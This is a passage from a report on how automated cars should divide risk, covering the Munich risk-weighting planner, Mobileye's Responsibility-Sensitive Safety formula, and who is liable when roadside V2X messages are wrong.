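Criminal law is less reassuring for a maker that programs a car to swerve into a bystander. The commission notes that a human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, because of the emergency. An engineer who programs the same choice in advance is not acting in an emergency. Staying in the lane and braking is therefore legally safer, even when it kills more people than swerving would.

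In California a maker could cite its compliance with the German rule as evidence of care, but a jury could give this little weight. A "fewest deaths" design might pass the risk-benefit test, since the alternatives would kill more people. But it could fail the consumer expectation test, because people on a pavement don't expect a car to steer at them. An internal document that put paying passengers ahead of pedestrians would probably be worse for the maker, and could help a claimant argue for punitive damages like those in the Benavides case.

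In any of these courts, the maker would also have to explain how the car got into the dilemma. Suppose the three pedestrians came into view 15 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, even the best system in the earlier comparison would hit them. At 30 km/h, a car that reacted no faster than a human would stop in time and would not have to choose a victim. If the car passed the van too fast, its maker could be liable for that, whichever rule the car followed in the last second.

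## Decision rules that spread risk in ordinary driving

Passing a parked van at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves the passenger about three seconds and puts anyone standing behind the van in more danger. This is a choice between people's interests even if nobody gets hurt. Lane position also involves such a choice. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving away from the lorry makes the car's passengers safer and the cyclist less safe.

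Every trip involves choices about risk. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin, who argued that how a car brakes, how far it stays behind the vehicle ahead and how it passes cyclists are all moral choices about risk. The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 treated unavoidable crashes as an extreme case of the same problem.

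Two published methods show how software could spread risk in ordinary driving. One, from researchers at the Technical University of Munich, estimates the risk to each person and compares possible paths using explicit weights. The other, from the driver assistance technology company Mobileye, sets minimum safe distances and assigns responsibility for a crash to whoever fails to keep them.

### Measuring risk

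Both the Munich researchers and many safety engineers define risk as

*R* = *p* × *H*,

where *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible harm). This is the same product as *P* × *L* in Learned Hand's formula, except that it measures injury instead of money. A collision with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a harm of 0.4 carries a risk of 0.0004. So does a collision that is half as likely and twice as harmful.

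Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, use American crash data to estimate harm, based on the probability that a collision causes a serious injury. They leave out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and sex. They use one set of figures for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

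Their estimate depends largely on how much a collision changes each party's speed. If a 1,800 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. The cyclist suffers nearly all the harm, whoever caused the collision.

### How the Munich planner chooses a path

The planner works in four steps:

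1. It generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds, with different speeds and positions on the road.
2. It estimates the risk to each road user on each path. A neural network predicts where the others may go, and the planner calculates the probability of a collision at each moment, multiplies it by the harm and keeps the highest result.
3. It sorts the paths into four groups: valid paths, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, paths that lead to a collision, and paths the car physically can't follow.
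4. It takes the best group that contains any paths and picks the one with the lowest cost. For valid paths, the cost includes comfort and progress as well as risk. For the others, only risk counts.

A tenth of a second later the planner starts again. The cost of risk is

*J* = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>,

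where each *w* is a weight that somebody has to choose, and the other terms are:

- *Total risk* (*J*<sub>B</sub>), the average of everybody's risk.
- *Equality* (*J*<sub>E</sub>), the average difference in risk between one person and another.
- *The worst-off person* (*J*<sub>M</sub>), the greatest harm that a collision could do to anyone, however unlikely it is. An exponent shrinks this term, because otherwise it would swamp the rest.
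- *Responsibility* (*J*<sub>R</sub>), which makes the risk to people who created the danger count for less, though never for nothing.

Someone can become responsible by breaking a traffic rule or following another vehicle too closely. Drivers of motor vehicles also always carry a little responsibility, depending on the vehicle's weight, because they bring more danger to the road than cyclists do.

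The responsibility term is the most doubtful of the four. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that software can't distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing an attacker. The term could also treat children harshly, because a child who runs after a ball breaks the same rule as a reckless adult, and a planner that ignores age can't assign the child less responsibility.

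### Passing a cyclist

Suppose an automated car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches from the opposite direction. The automated car can stay in its lane and pass the cyclist closely, or move over towards the oncoming car. The example leaves out the automated car's own passengers to keep the arithmetic simple. It also uses far higher risks than those in normal traffic, since a risk of 0.00080 means roughly one serious injury in 1,250 passes.

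| | Stay in lane | Move over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.00080 | 0.00016 | |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0.00003 | 0.00072 | |
| Total risk | 0.00083 | 0.00088 | Stay |
| Difference between the two | 0.00077 | 0.00056 | Move |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.00080 | 0.00072 | Move |

A car that minimises total risk stays in its lane, which lowers the total by 0.00005 but leaves the cyclist with almost all the danger. A car that minimises inequality in risk, or the risk to the worst-off person, moves over. The oncoming driver could fairly object that moving over multiplies their risk by 24 to help someone else.

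Whether the car stays or moves over depends on how the terms are weighted. Geisslinger ran an online survey in which people answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two strangers. The answers of 247 participants gave average weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off person and 11.7% for equality. With those weights, the total-risk term favours staying by about 0.000013 and the equality term favours moving by about 0.000025, so the car moves over if the worst-off term is left out.

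The worst-off term complicates this because the Munich planner uses the greatest possible harm rather than the greatest risk. Suppose a collision would cause a harm of 0.4 to the cyclist or 0.6 to the oncoming driver. If both collisions are possible on both paths, the greatest possible harm is 0.6 either way, so the term makes no difference. If staying in the lane ruled out the head-on collision, the term would favour staying, even though the cyclist faces the highest risk. Two reasonable definitions of "worst-off" can therefore lead to opposite choices.

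Accounting for responsibility can also reverse the result. If the cyclist were riding without lights, and the planner therefore gave the cyclist's risk just 7% less weight in the total, the car would stay in its lane.

A careful driver would probably wait behind the cyclist until the oncoming car had passed. Setting a maximum acceptable risk can make an automated car do the same. If the limit were 0.00001, neither way of passing would be valid, and the car would have to wait, provided that waiting kept everyone's risk below the limit. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car with no limit overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, but stayed behind the scooter once a limit was set.

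### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from the United States, Europe and China. When they first gave all the weights the same value, the planner shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated car. Geisslinger's dissertation repeated the test with the survey weights and compared several other planners. It measured total harm across the simulated crashes, on the same scale of 0 to 1 per person.

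| Planner | Automated car | Other vehicles | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off person only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Selfish (own risk only) | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

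Compared with the selfish planner, the planner with the survey weights cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and raised harm to the car's occupants by 6%. This is the strongest result in favour of the method. However, harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the increase for the automated car's occupants.

Most of the improvement came from counting everybody's risk, not from the fairness terms. A planner that minimised total risk alone protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well and caused slightly less harm overall. The worst-off rule did badly even for the people it might seem to favour, probably because it gives too much weight to severe but very unlikely crashes.

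A limit on acceptable risk made more difference than the choice between these two planners. With the survey weights, a limit of 0.00001 per person lowered the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the limit to 0.000001 raised the harm to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the increase to the simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths and may drive into a car that slows down.

The main weakness of the evidence is that the other road users followed fixed paths and could not react to the automated car, so the researchers had to leave out the responsibility term. Many scenes were also deliberately difficult, and there were so few crashes that small differences between planners may be due to chance. The software was also too slow for a real car. Checking 100 paths took about 270 milliseconds on one laptop processor core, and the car needs a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Running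 the calculations in parallel could fix this. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### Newer planners

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) argues that existing planners estimate risk only from the automated car's point of view. The risk may be different from a cyclist's point of view, because the cyclist doesn't know what the car is about to do. The paper presents a planner that can switch between the viewpoints of different road users and drives more cautiously when others would find its actions hard to predict. The researchers found that risk estimated from other road users' viewpoints generally differed from risk estimated from the car's.

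*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a car by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The paper argues that a car should be able to do more than react ethically in rare emergencies. It also describes an earlier design that ranks road users by priority and reduces the risk to each in turn. Ranking avoids exact weights, but if a cyclist came first, even a tiny gain for the cyclist could justify a large risk to an oncoming driver.

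*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates paths by how well they match human reasons, which is close to the tracking condition for meaningful human control. All three approaches depend on someone deciding which risks and reasons matter most.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye instead began by asking what a car has to do so that it never causes a crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) doubted that mileage could answer this. They calculated that showing a car was a thousand times safer than a human driver would take about 30 billion miles. That is over a hundred times the distance Waymo has driven, and any change to the planning software would restart the count.

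They also pointed out that no car can be sure of avoiding every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. They therefore wrote five rules for avoiding blame, and called the method Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way. For example, a car with a green light still has to brake for one stuck in the junction.
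4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a formula for the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*).

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. *ρ* is the response time of the car behind, and *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time. The car behind then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most *B*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

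Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 3 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind covers 7.5 + 0.4 metres before braking and 34.0 metres while braking. The car ahead covers 14.1 metres before it stops. The minimum distance is therefore

7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres,

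or about 28 metres. At this speed the car behind covers that distance in 1.9 seconds, which is close to the familiar two-second rule.

When the gap becomes too short, the car behind must make a "proper response", which means starting to brake within the response time, at a rate of at least *b*, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never hits the car ahead, provided that the other driver doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. This is because each proper response either restores the safe gap or stops the car before a collision. Similar definitions cover sideways distance, oncoming traffic and junctions.

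The car can make the calculation separately for each nearby vehicle and obey the strictest limit. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a way to use RSS with software that is too complicated to prove safe. That software normally drives, but a simple controller takes over when an RSS condition fails and hands back control once the condition holds again by a comfortable margin. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) extends RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car.

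### How the formula assigns blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as an interpretation of the duty of care in negligence law. After a collision, investigators would find the moment when the situation became dangerous and check how each party responded. Anyone who failed to make the proper response would be responsible.

For example, one of two cars driving side by side moves into the other's lane and is hit from behind. The sideways gap was the last to become unsafe, so the car that cut in should have stopped moving across and is responsible. In another example from the paper, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light. The car must brake if it still has room to stop. If it doesn't have room, it is not responsible.

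These definitions could simplify many disputes, because a car's records would show the speeds, distances and braking. But they can also assign fault in ways few courts would accept. Suppose the driver ahead sees a child and brakes at 9 m/s², harder than the assumed maximum of 8 m/s². The car behind would need 29.4 metres to be sure of stopping in time. If it kept the required 28 metres, responded properly and still hit the car ahead, the driver who braked for the child would be at fault under the formula.

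### Where the formula is weak

The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows for the example above.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 28 metres |
| The car behind takes 1 second to respond | 43 metres |
| The car behind brakes at 8 m/s² | 11 metres |
| The car behind brakes at only 3 m/s² | 39 metres |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 31 metres |
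| The car ahead could stop instantly | 42 metres |

A maker that chooses optimistic values for the formula can satisfy it while following closely. Very cautious values make a car safer but could leave it blocking traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) explains why the true values are hard to know. A car can't sense how good another car's brakes and tyres are. Its own brakes may be hot, wet or worn, and ice, hills and bends change its stopping distance. The paper proposes dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, each with its own values. The proof then holds within each set, but the car can still misjudge which set it is in.

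Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the original formula misses, because it compares only where the two cars stop. The original proof assumes that the car ahead has the better brakes. If the car behind instead brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the car behind is still accelerating when the car ahead starts to brake, and would hit it before the better brakes took effect if the gap were less than about 2.4 metres. Their corrected formula covers this case.

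Hidden people are a bigger problem, because no formula can tell a car whether someone is standing behind a van. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that assuming the worst about every hidden spot would make a car far too timid, so the software needs a reasonable assumption. For a car that takes one second to respond and brakes at 8 m/s², the choice of assumption sets the speed in the junction crash:

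- If nobody will step out, the car can pass at 50 km/h.
- If somebody may step out 18 metres ahead, it can pass at no more than 39 km/h.
- If somebody may step out 10 metres ahead, it can pass at no more than 25 km/h.

The choice of assumption also determines who is responsible for the pedestrian's injuries. It is the pedestrian herself under the first assumption and the car under the second. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the decision about care is made in choosing the assumption, before the proof begins.

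RSS also can't make trade-offs. It divides situations into safe and dangerous, and doesn't consider how badly anyone would be hurt. In the cyclist example, it would accept any path that kept the minimum distance from both the cyclist and the oncoming car, however unevenly that path divided the remaining risk. The two methods could work together, with RSS ruling out some paths and a cost function choosing among the rest.

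### Who should set the numbers

Makers know their own vehicles best and can measure response times and braking more easily than anyone else. But they have a commercial reason to favour their passengers and to choose assumptions that keep the car moving. The people most affected by these choices, such as cyclists, are not the makers' customers.

A standards body can reduce this problem by making companies use the same list of assumptions. IEEE 2846, a standard from the international engineering association IEEE, sets out the minimum assumptions that developers must consider about what other road users might reasonably do. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a driver should expect a pedestrian beside the road to jump out at any moment. An amendment in May 2026 added more situations and types of road user, according to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (2026).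 A companion guide, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), covers how to find and check suitable values for these assumptions.

Listing an assumption does not settle how much risk is fair. The IEEE working group also says that following the companion guide does not guarantee a safe system. IEEE sells the standard, so a pedestrian would have to buy it to find out what behavior cars should be designed to expect from her.

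Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set reasonable values for the RSS assumptions. Geisslinger and colleagues think the weights and the maximum risk should come from a social consensus, and note that speed limits already reflect a public decision about how much risk to accept for mobility. Agreement will be hard to reach. Most of the participants in Geisslinger's survey were men, many of them Germans in their twenties, and their answers varied widely. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that averaging such answers produces a compromise rather than a consensus.

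The European expert group recommended giving users more choice, but a passenger's settings would affect strangers who had no say in them, as would an owner's choice of crash rule.

The work should be divided according to who bears the risk. Regulators should set the values that protect people outside the car, including the maximum risk, the limits on the weights and what cars must assume about hidden pedestrians. Standards bodies can define the measurements and tests. Makers should supply and prove the figures for their own brakes and sensors. Regulators will sometimes be slow or wrong, but the public can challenge a published rule more easily than a setting inside a company's software.

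### What publishing the numbers would mean for liability

Geisslinger suggests two ways to check how a car divides risk. Makers could report their ethical settings, or regulators could test cars in situations where different principles lead to different paths. Full reporting might reveal trade secrets, and it doesn't work well for neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to read from the code. Testing avoids both problems, but someone must decide what counts as a pass.

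Publishing the weights would help injured people a lot, because a selfish setting is almost impossible to detect from a single crash. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish and survey-weighted planners usually chose very similar paths, and the difference showed only in the totals. A cyclist hit by a car with the selfish setting might find nothing suspicious in its records unless she also knew the weights.

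According to Geisslinger, EU legislation of August 2022 forbids fully automated vehicles from prioritising the lives of people inside over those of people outside. Under the new EU product liability directive, a court would have to presume that a car breaking this rule was defective, so published weights that favoured passengers could provide most of what the cyclist needs to prove her claim.

If the law fixed the weights, publishing them would help the maker instead, because the cyclist could not win by arguing for different ones. She could still argue that the car misjudged her position or that its brakes were worse than the maker had stated.

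Published RSS values would also make some claims easier to prove. Suppose a maker assumed that its car could always brake at 8 m/s² and let it follow 11 metres behind other cars at 54 km/h. If the car could brake at only 6 m/s² on a damp road, it needed 16.5 metres. An injured person could show this with simple arithmetic and the car's records, and an American court could consider a longer following distance as an obvious alternative design.

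Some makers might respond by avoiding explicit weights, so that they have none to publish. That would be a bad result, because in Geisslinger's tests the planner with no risk term caused almost twice as much harm as the one with the survey weights. Courts and regulators should therefore not treat a maker that states its weights more harshly than one that never considered the question. For software without readable weights, regulators could require the same driving tests and publish the results.

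## Who answers for a wrong message from the road

Every decision rule described so far depends on the car's information about its surroundings. In the junction crash, the parked van hides the pedestrian from the car's own sensors, but a camera on a lamp post might have a clear view of her, and a roadside unit could warn the car. The car would then depend on equipment that its maker neither built nor maintains.

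### From the roadside camera to the brakes

*National Road Authority guidance on legal and ethical use of data* (Kotilainen and Kulmala, 2025), a study for the Conference of European Directors of Roads, divides the handling of traffic information into collecting it, processing it, providing it as a service and presenting it to the user. In a driverless car, the final stage is the software's decision to brake or drive on. The table traces a message that a crossing is clear through these stages.

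| Step | What happens | Who is in charge | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A camera films the crossing | The road authority or its maintenance contractor | Dirt covers the lens |
| Interpret | Software looks for people in the picture | The equipment maker or a data provider | The software misses somebody in dark clothes |
| Send | A roadside unit signs and broadcasts the result | Whoever operates the unit, often the road authority | The message goes out late |
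| Receive | The car checks the signature and the time | The carmaker | The car accepts an old message |
| Combine | The car compares the message with its own sensors | The carmaker | The car gives the message too much weight |
| Act | The car brakes or keeps its speed | The carmaker | The car brakes too late |

The signature is a digital certificate that lets the car confirm that a message came from a genuine roadside unit (Häfner, Ott and Schmitt, 2023, *Vehicular Cooperative Maneuvers*). It can't confirm that the crossing is clear, because a genuine unit with a dirty lens will also sign incorrect messages.

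The car usually makes the final decision. *Intersection Safety Warning and Collision Avoidance* describes a service for junctions with traffic lights in which the infrastructure sends the signal timing and the junction's layout. The car then calculates whether it can cross safely, and warns the driver or brakes if it can't.

Responsibility for the earlier steps is less settled. Radics, Helfert and colleagues (2020), in *Report on stakeholder responsibilities in the areas of data exchange*, found that the literature had not examined in detail who was responsible for what. They surveyed 53 people in 10 countries, who broadly agreed on the steps but were unsure how a central access point for collecting and distributing the data would work.

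### A false all-clear at the junction

Suppose the roadside unit reports that the crossing behind the van is clear. Without the message, the car would have slowed to 30 km/h and stopped in time. Because of the message, it stays at 50 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 41 km/h. The false message is therefore a cause of her injuries, but who is liable depends on why it was false:

- *The lens was dirty.* The road authority was careless if it knew about the dirt or skipped its usual inspections. If a contractor did the maintenance, the contractor may be liable as well.
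- *The software often misses people at dusk.* This is a design defect, for which the equipment maker is liable.
- *The message was out of date.* Suppose it was true when the unit sent it and two seconds old when the car used it. Somebody walking at 5 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time, enough to step out from behind a van. The data provider may be liable for the delay, or the carmaker for accepting an old message.
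- *The car relied on the message too much.* The carmaker is liable if a careful maker would not have let one unconfirmed message decide the car's speed.

More than one of these may be true. In California the pedestrian would have to work out which, but in Germany they would not, because the keeper's insurer pays first.

The law firm CMS accepts in *Autonomous vehicles under pressure* (2026) that road authorities and private road operators may be liable when faulty sensors or poorly maintained networks cause a crash. There is little case law on this. In a Texas Department of Transportation video, a speaker on its study of automated vehicle liability said that incidents had occurred but none had gone to trial.

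Older cases suggest that missing and false messages may lead to different results. *Liability*, by the World Road Association (PIARC), gives the example of a driver who crashes on ice and blames the road authority for not putting up a warning. The claim would normally fail because drivers are responsible for watching the road and the weather themselves.

In a Colorado case, a traffic light was dark in one direction while the cross traffic still had green. The appeals court ruled that the city was not liable, according to The Gazette's *Colorado Springs not liable for collision resulting from inoperative traffic light* (2024). Liability under the statute required signals that actually conflicted, and a driver facing a dark light has to treat it as a stop sign.

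A roadside unit that stops transmitting is like the dark light, and the car should drive as if the unit did not exist. A false all-clear is more like a signal that shows green to two conflicting directions. The pedestrian's claim against the road authority would therefore be stronger than the Colorado driver's, at least where the law has a similar exception.

### Advice and instructions

PIARC's general principle is that the more authoritative a system's advice is, the less responsibility the user keeps. In *Intelligent transport systems* (2015), a technical report on liability for C-ITS, the international standards body ISO similarly distinguishes systems that advise a driver from systems that override the driver, and expects liability to change as services move from one to the other. The table applies this principle to messages that an automated car might receive.

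| Message | Can the car disregard it? | Who mainly answers if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The crossing is clear" | Yes | The carmaker, with the sender sharing the loss if it was careless |
| "This lane is closed" | Not if the law makes the message binding | The sender, unless the car ignored an obvious danger |
| "Cross the junction in this two-second slot" | Only by giving up the slot | The junction's operator |
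| "Steer left and stop" in an automated car park | No | The car park's operator |

In some automated car parks, the infrastructure plans the car's movements and the car only carries them out. Häfner and colleagues report that under German requirements published in October 2022, the infrastructure provider, not the carmaker, is liable for accidents that happen while the system is operating. They add that it is unclear how liability would work for cars at level 3 or above on ordinary roads.

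An instruction to stop also differs from permission to go. A car must stop at a red light even if the junction looks empty, but a green light never obliges it to drive into somebody. An all-clear is a form of permission, so the carmaker would keep some responsibility even if the law required cars to obey roadside units.

Messages from the road come closer to instructions at a junction without traffic lights. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) examines a design in which cars buy the right to cross. Each car sends the junction's software its expected arrival time, speed, lane and intended turn, along with a sealed bid. The software works out which patches of road the car would occupy at each moment, accepts a set of bids that don't conflict, and rejects the rest. Cars whose bids are rejected can try again.

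Santos and colleagues consider three kinds of failure under Spanish and European law:

- If the junction gives two cars the same space at the same time, its manager is responsible.
- If a car misses its slot or leaves its path, its maker could be responsible.
- If the junction breaks down, the manager has to prevent an accident, but the car's designer could still be liable if the car was defective.

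This division is sensible because it makes each company answer for what it controls. It would still need new legislation, since Spanish traffic law does not provide for junction managers. Santos and colleagues also want the junction to have compulsory insurance, and records of bids and slots to be kept for about five years. They would let drivers who can't or won't pay cross free after a wait, because roads are public property in Spain.

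The system as described covers only vehicles and the junction manager. If the manager gave a car a slot while the pedestrian was on the crossing, it would not have double-booked the space, but its permission would be just as wrong. A real junction would need to reserve space for people who send no messages.

### The duty to cross-check

Häfner and colleagues, two of whom work at BMW, write that cars already at least compare V2X warnings with their own sensor data, and that no automated manoeuvre depends only on a basic safety message. Software can catch some false messages. In a demonstration described in ITS International's *Commsignia stops AVs behaving badly*, it detected a contradiction when a message reported something where the car's radar showed nothing. It also filtered out a message that a traffic light was green in all directions.

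A court would therefore probably expect a carmaker to check messages against the car's own sensors whenever it can. The check costs little, since the sensors are already on the car. It should catch false all-clears as well as false warnings. *CooTest* (2024), a paper on testing these systems, uses the term "misleading cooperation error" for cases where shared data makes a car miss an object that its own sensors had correctly detected. A maker whose car detected a pedestrian but discarded the detection because of a false all-clear would have a very weak defence.

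One objection to a strict duty to cross-check is that it would remove much of the benefit of sharing data. Shared data helps most with hidden and distant objects (*When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception*, 2025), which a car can't check for itself. A car at 50 km/h that reacts in one second and brakes hard needs about 26 metres to stop. In the Australian trials, roadside units gave the car 35 metres and its own laser scanner gave it only 11, so a car that waited for its scanner to confirm the hazard would get the confirmation too late to stop.

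Treating warnings and all-clears differently would solve part of this problem. A false warning that somebody is behind the van delays the passenger by about three seconds, while a false all-clear may cost the pedestrian 400,000 euros. A car could therefore slow down gently after an unconfirmed warning, brake hard only for hazards that its own sensors confirm, and never speed up because of an all-clear. This rule keeps most of the safety benefit but loses the time that all-clears could save.

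Under Learned Hand's test, even this may be too strict. With the figures used earlier, slowing down beside a van saves 8 cents in avoided injuries and costs 1.7 cents of the passenger's time. If the roadside unit detects 99% of hidden pedestrians, slowing down after an all-clear prevents only 0.08 cents of harm. Keeping to 50 km/h would be reasonable if the unit missed fewer than about one hidden pedestrian in five.

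That result assumes that the carmaker knows how often the unit is wrong, which it usually doesn't at present. The errors may also come at the worst times, because dusk and rain make detection harder for both the roadside camera and the car's cameras. A careful human driver would probably slow down then anyway. Until road authorities publish reliable error rates, carmakers should use all-clears only to confirm what their cars' sensors show.

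Cross-checking is even harder when cars exchange plans. A sensor can measure where another car is, but not whether it will give way in three seconds as planned. Häfner and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed study that defined how much security such cooperation would need.

### How immunity protects Texas road agencies

A road authority may be at fault and still owe nothing, because many governments have sovereign immunity and can't be sued without their consent. The most detailed study of what this means for automated vehicles is *Investigate Potential Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Liability Issues Within TxDOT* (Hansen, Hwang and colleagues, 2024, project 0-7130). According to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's summary, the team reviewed 45 documents, interviewed 14 specialists and worked through seven hypothetical cases.

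The main finding was that Texas agencies are "pretty well protected", in the words of the TxDOT video. People can sue in two situations: when an employee's careless or intentional act while operating a vehicle or equipment causes the harm, or when the condition or use of property, such as a road, causes it. Damages against the state are capped at $250,000 per person and $500,000 per incident.

Three of the invented cases concern information:

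- *A damaged sign.* Hail leaves a warning about a broken guardrail legible to people but not to an automated lorry, which hits the guardrail and falls off the road. The lorry's owner gets nothing from the agency, which didn't know about the problem, and has to pay for the damage to the road.
- *Wrong data about roadworks.* The agency's contractor tells cars that the lanes have not changed. A car drives into the roadworks and kills a worker. The agency should have known that the data might be wrong, so it would be liable for injuries to people in the car, but not for the car itself. The worker's family can get only workers' compensation from the agency. The agency can sue the contractor for breach of contract.
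- *An icy bridge.* A car reports ice, and the agency's computer adds the bridge to an unsorted list for treatment. Four hours later a lorry crashes there. The agency may be liable for the injuries, because the report gave it notice of the danger.

Liability gives road agencies a reason to refuse data from cars. An agency that collects the data learns about more dangers, such as icy bridges, than it can deal with, and each report may later count against it in court. Refusing the data lowers that legal risk but makes the roads more dangerous.

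The roadworks case might not help the pedestrian in the junction crash. It depends on treating changed lanes as a hazard similar to a hole or an obstruction in the road, and a parked van at an ordinary crossing probably doesn't qualify. She could argue that the roadside unit was a faulty traffic signal or warning device, but Hansen and colleagues find that Texas law does not address whether that exception covers messages to automated vehicles, or whether electronic data can count as property. Even if she succeeded, the cap would leave her well short of 400,000 euros.

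Hansen and colleagues suggest that the legislature could settle these questions in the agency's favour by excluding smart roadside devices and government data from the exceptions to immunity, and by requiring automated vehicles to obey the devices. Each change is defensible on its own, since an agency that faces lawsuits over every message may send none, and signals are little use if cars can ignore them. But the two changes together would let the state give binding instructions without being liable for wrong ones, and the carmaker or the victim would pay for the state's mistakes.

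### European rules on accuracy

European road authorities have less certainty. Kotilainen and Kulmala found that EU law requires member states to make traffic data available in set formats through national access points, but contains no direct technical standard for the data's accuracy. Member states must agree on minimum quality requirements with the companies and authorities involved, and anyone who uses the data must help report errors to its source without delay.

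Many road authorities publish data "for information only". Road authority representatives at a 2024 meeting in Ghent concluded that this label means nothing in practice to road users and does not remove liability. Their conclusion is a professional judgement, since no European court case about harm from incorrect traffic data came up in the study's interviews. One workshop participant did describe an accident in a Dutch tunnel after a contractor failed to update information in time.

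One road authority worried that if it regularly warned of slippery roads, drivers might assume that a road without a warning was not slippery. An automated car could make the same mistake if its software treated the absence of a warning as an all-clear.

### Whether road data is a product

The roadside unit and its software are products under the new EU product liability directive, but plain information is not, so it is unclear whether the message itself counts as a product.

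The directive's explanatory text extends liability to digital services that a product needs in order to perform one of its functions, provided that the manufacturer controls them. One example is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. The result for the false all-clear would therefore depend on how it reached the car:

- If the carmaker bought the data and built it into a feature for detecting hidden pedestrians, the feed would probably count as part of the car. The carmaker would be liable for a defect in it, and the data provider might be too.
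- If the road authority broadcast the message to every passing car, the carmaker would not control it and the car could drive without it. The message would probably be plain information, so she would have to prove that the authority was careless.

Kotilainen and Kulmala raise a harder case, in which a road authority publishes a wrong digital traffic rule and a navigation company relies on it. They ask whether the rule could be a "data product" for which the authority is responsible, and leave the answer to future judgments. If a court decided that it was, authorities would have a strong reason to check their data, but also a reason to publish less of it.

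The directive's distinction gives carmakers a reasonable incentive to choose good data suppliers, because a maker that depends on a data feed has to accept liability for it. There is still a gap for public broadcasts, where the sender may have immunity and has no contract with the receiver.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | The sender refuses responsibility for errors | The carmaker or its insurer, and the victim if a court accepts it |
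| Quality levels | An independent body rates each data source | Authorities that can't afford good data, and people who use their roads |
| Contract | The companies agree in advance who pays | Small suppliers that have to accept the risk, and victims if the supplier can't pay |
| Shared insurance | Everyone in the chain pays for one policy, which compensates the victim first | Careful companies, if everyone pays the same premium |
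| Immunity | The law bars claims against the road authority | The victim, or whoever else has to pay |

Open data licences often include disclaimers, but PIARC notes that courts enforce such terms only if they are reasonable and fair. The pedestrian never agreed to any terms, so a disclaimer should not defeat her claim, though it could stop the carmaker from recovering its loss from the road authority.

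*Quality levels* address the actual problem, which is that carmakers don't know how far to trust a message. The Traveller Information Services Association, an industry body, has proposed rating real-time traffic data from one to five stars, with three as the minimum for use. A rating describes a source's usual quality and can't show that a particular message is right. Workshop participants blamed poor public data mainly on a lack of funding, so data may stay poor on the roads where it is worst.

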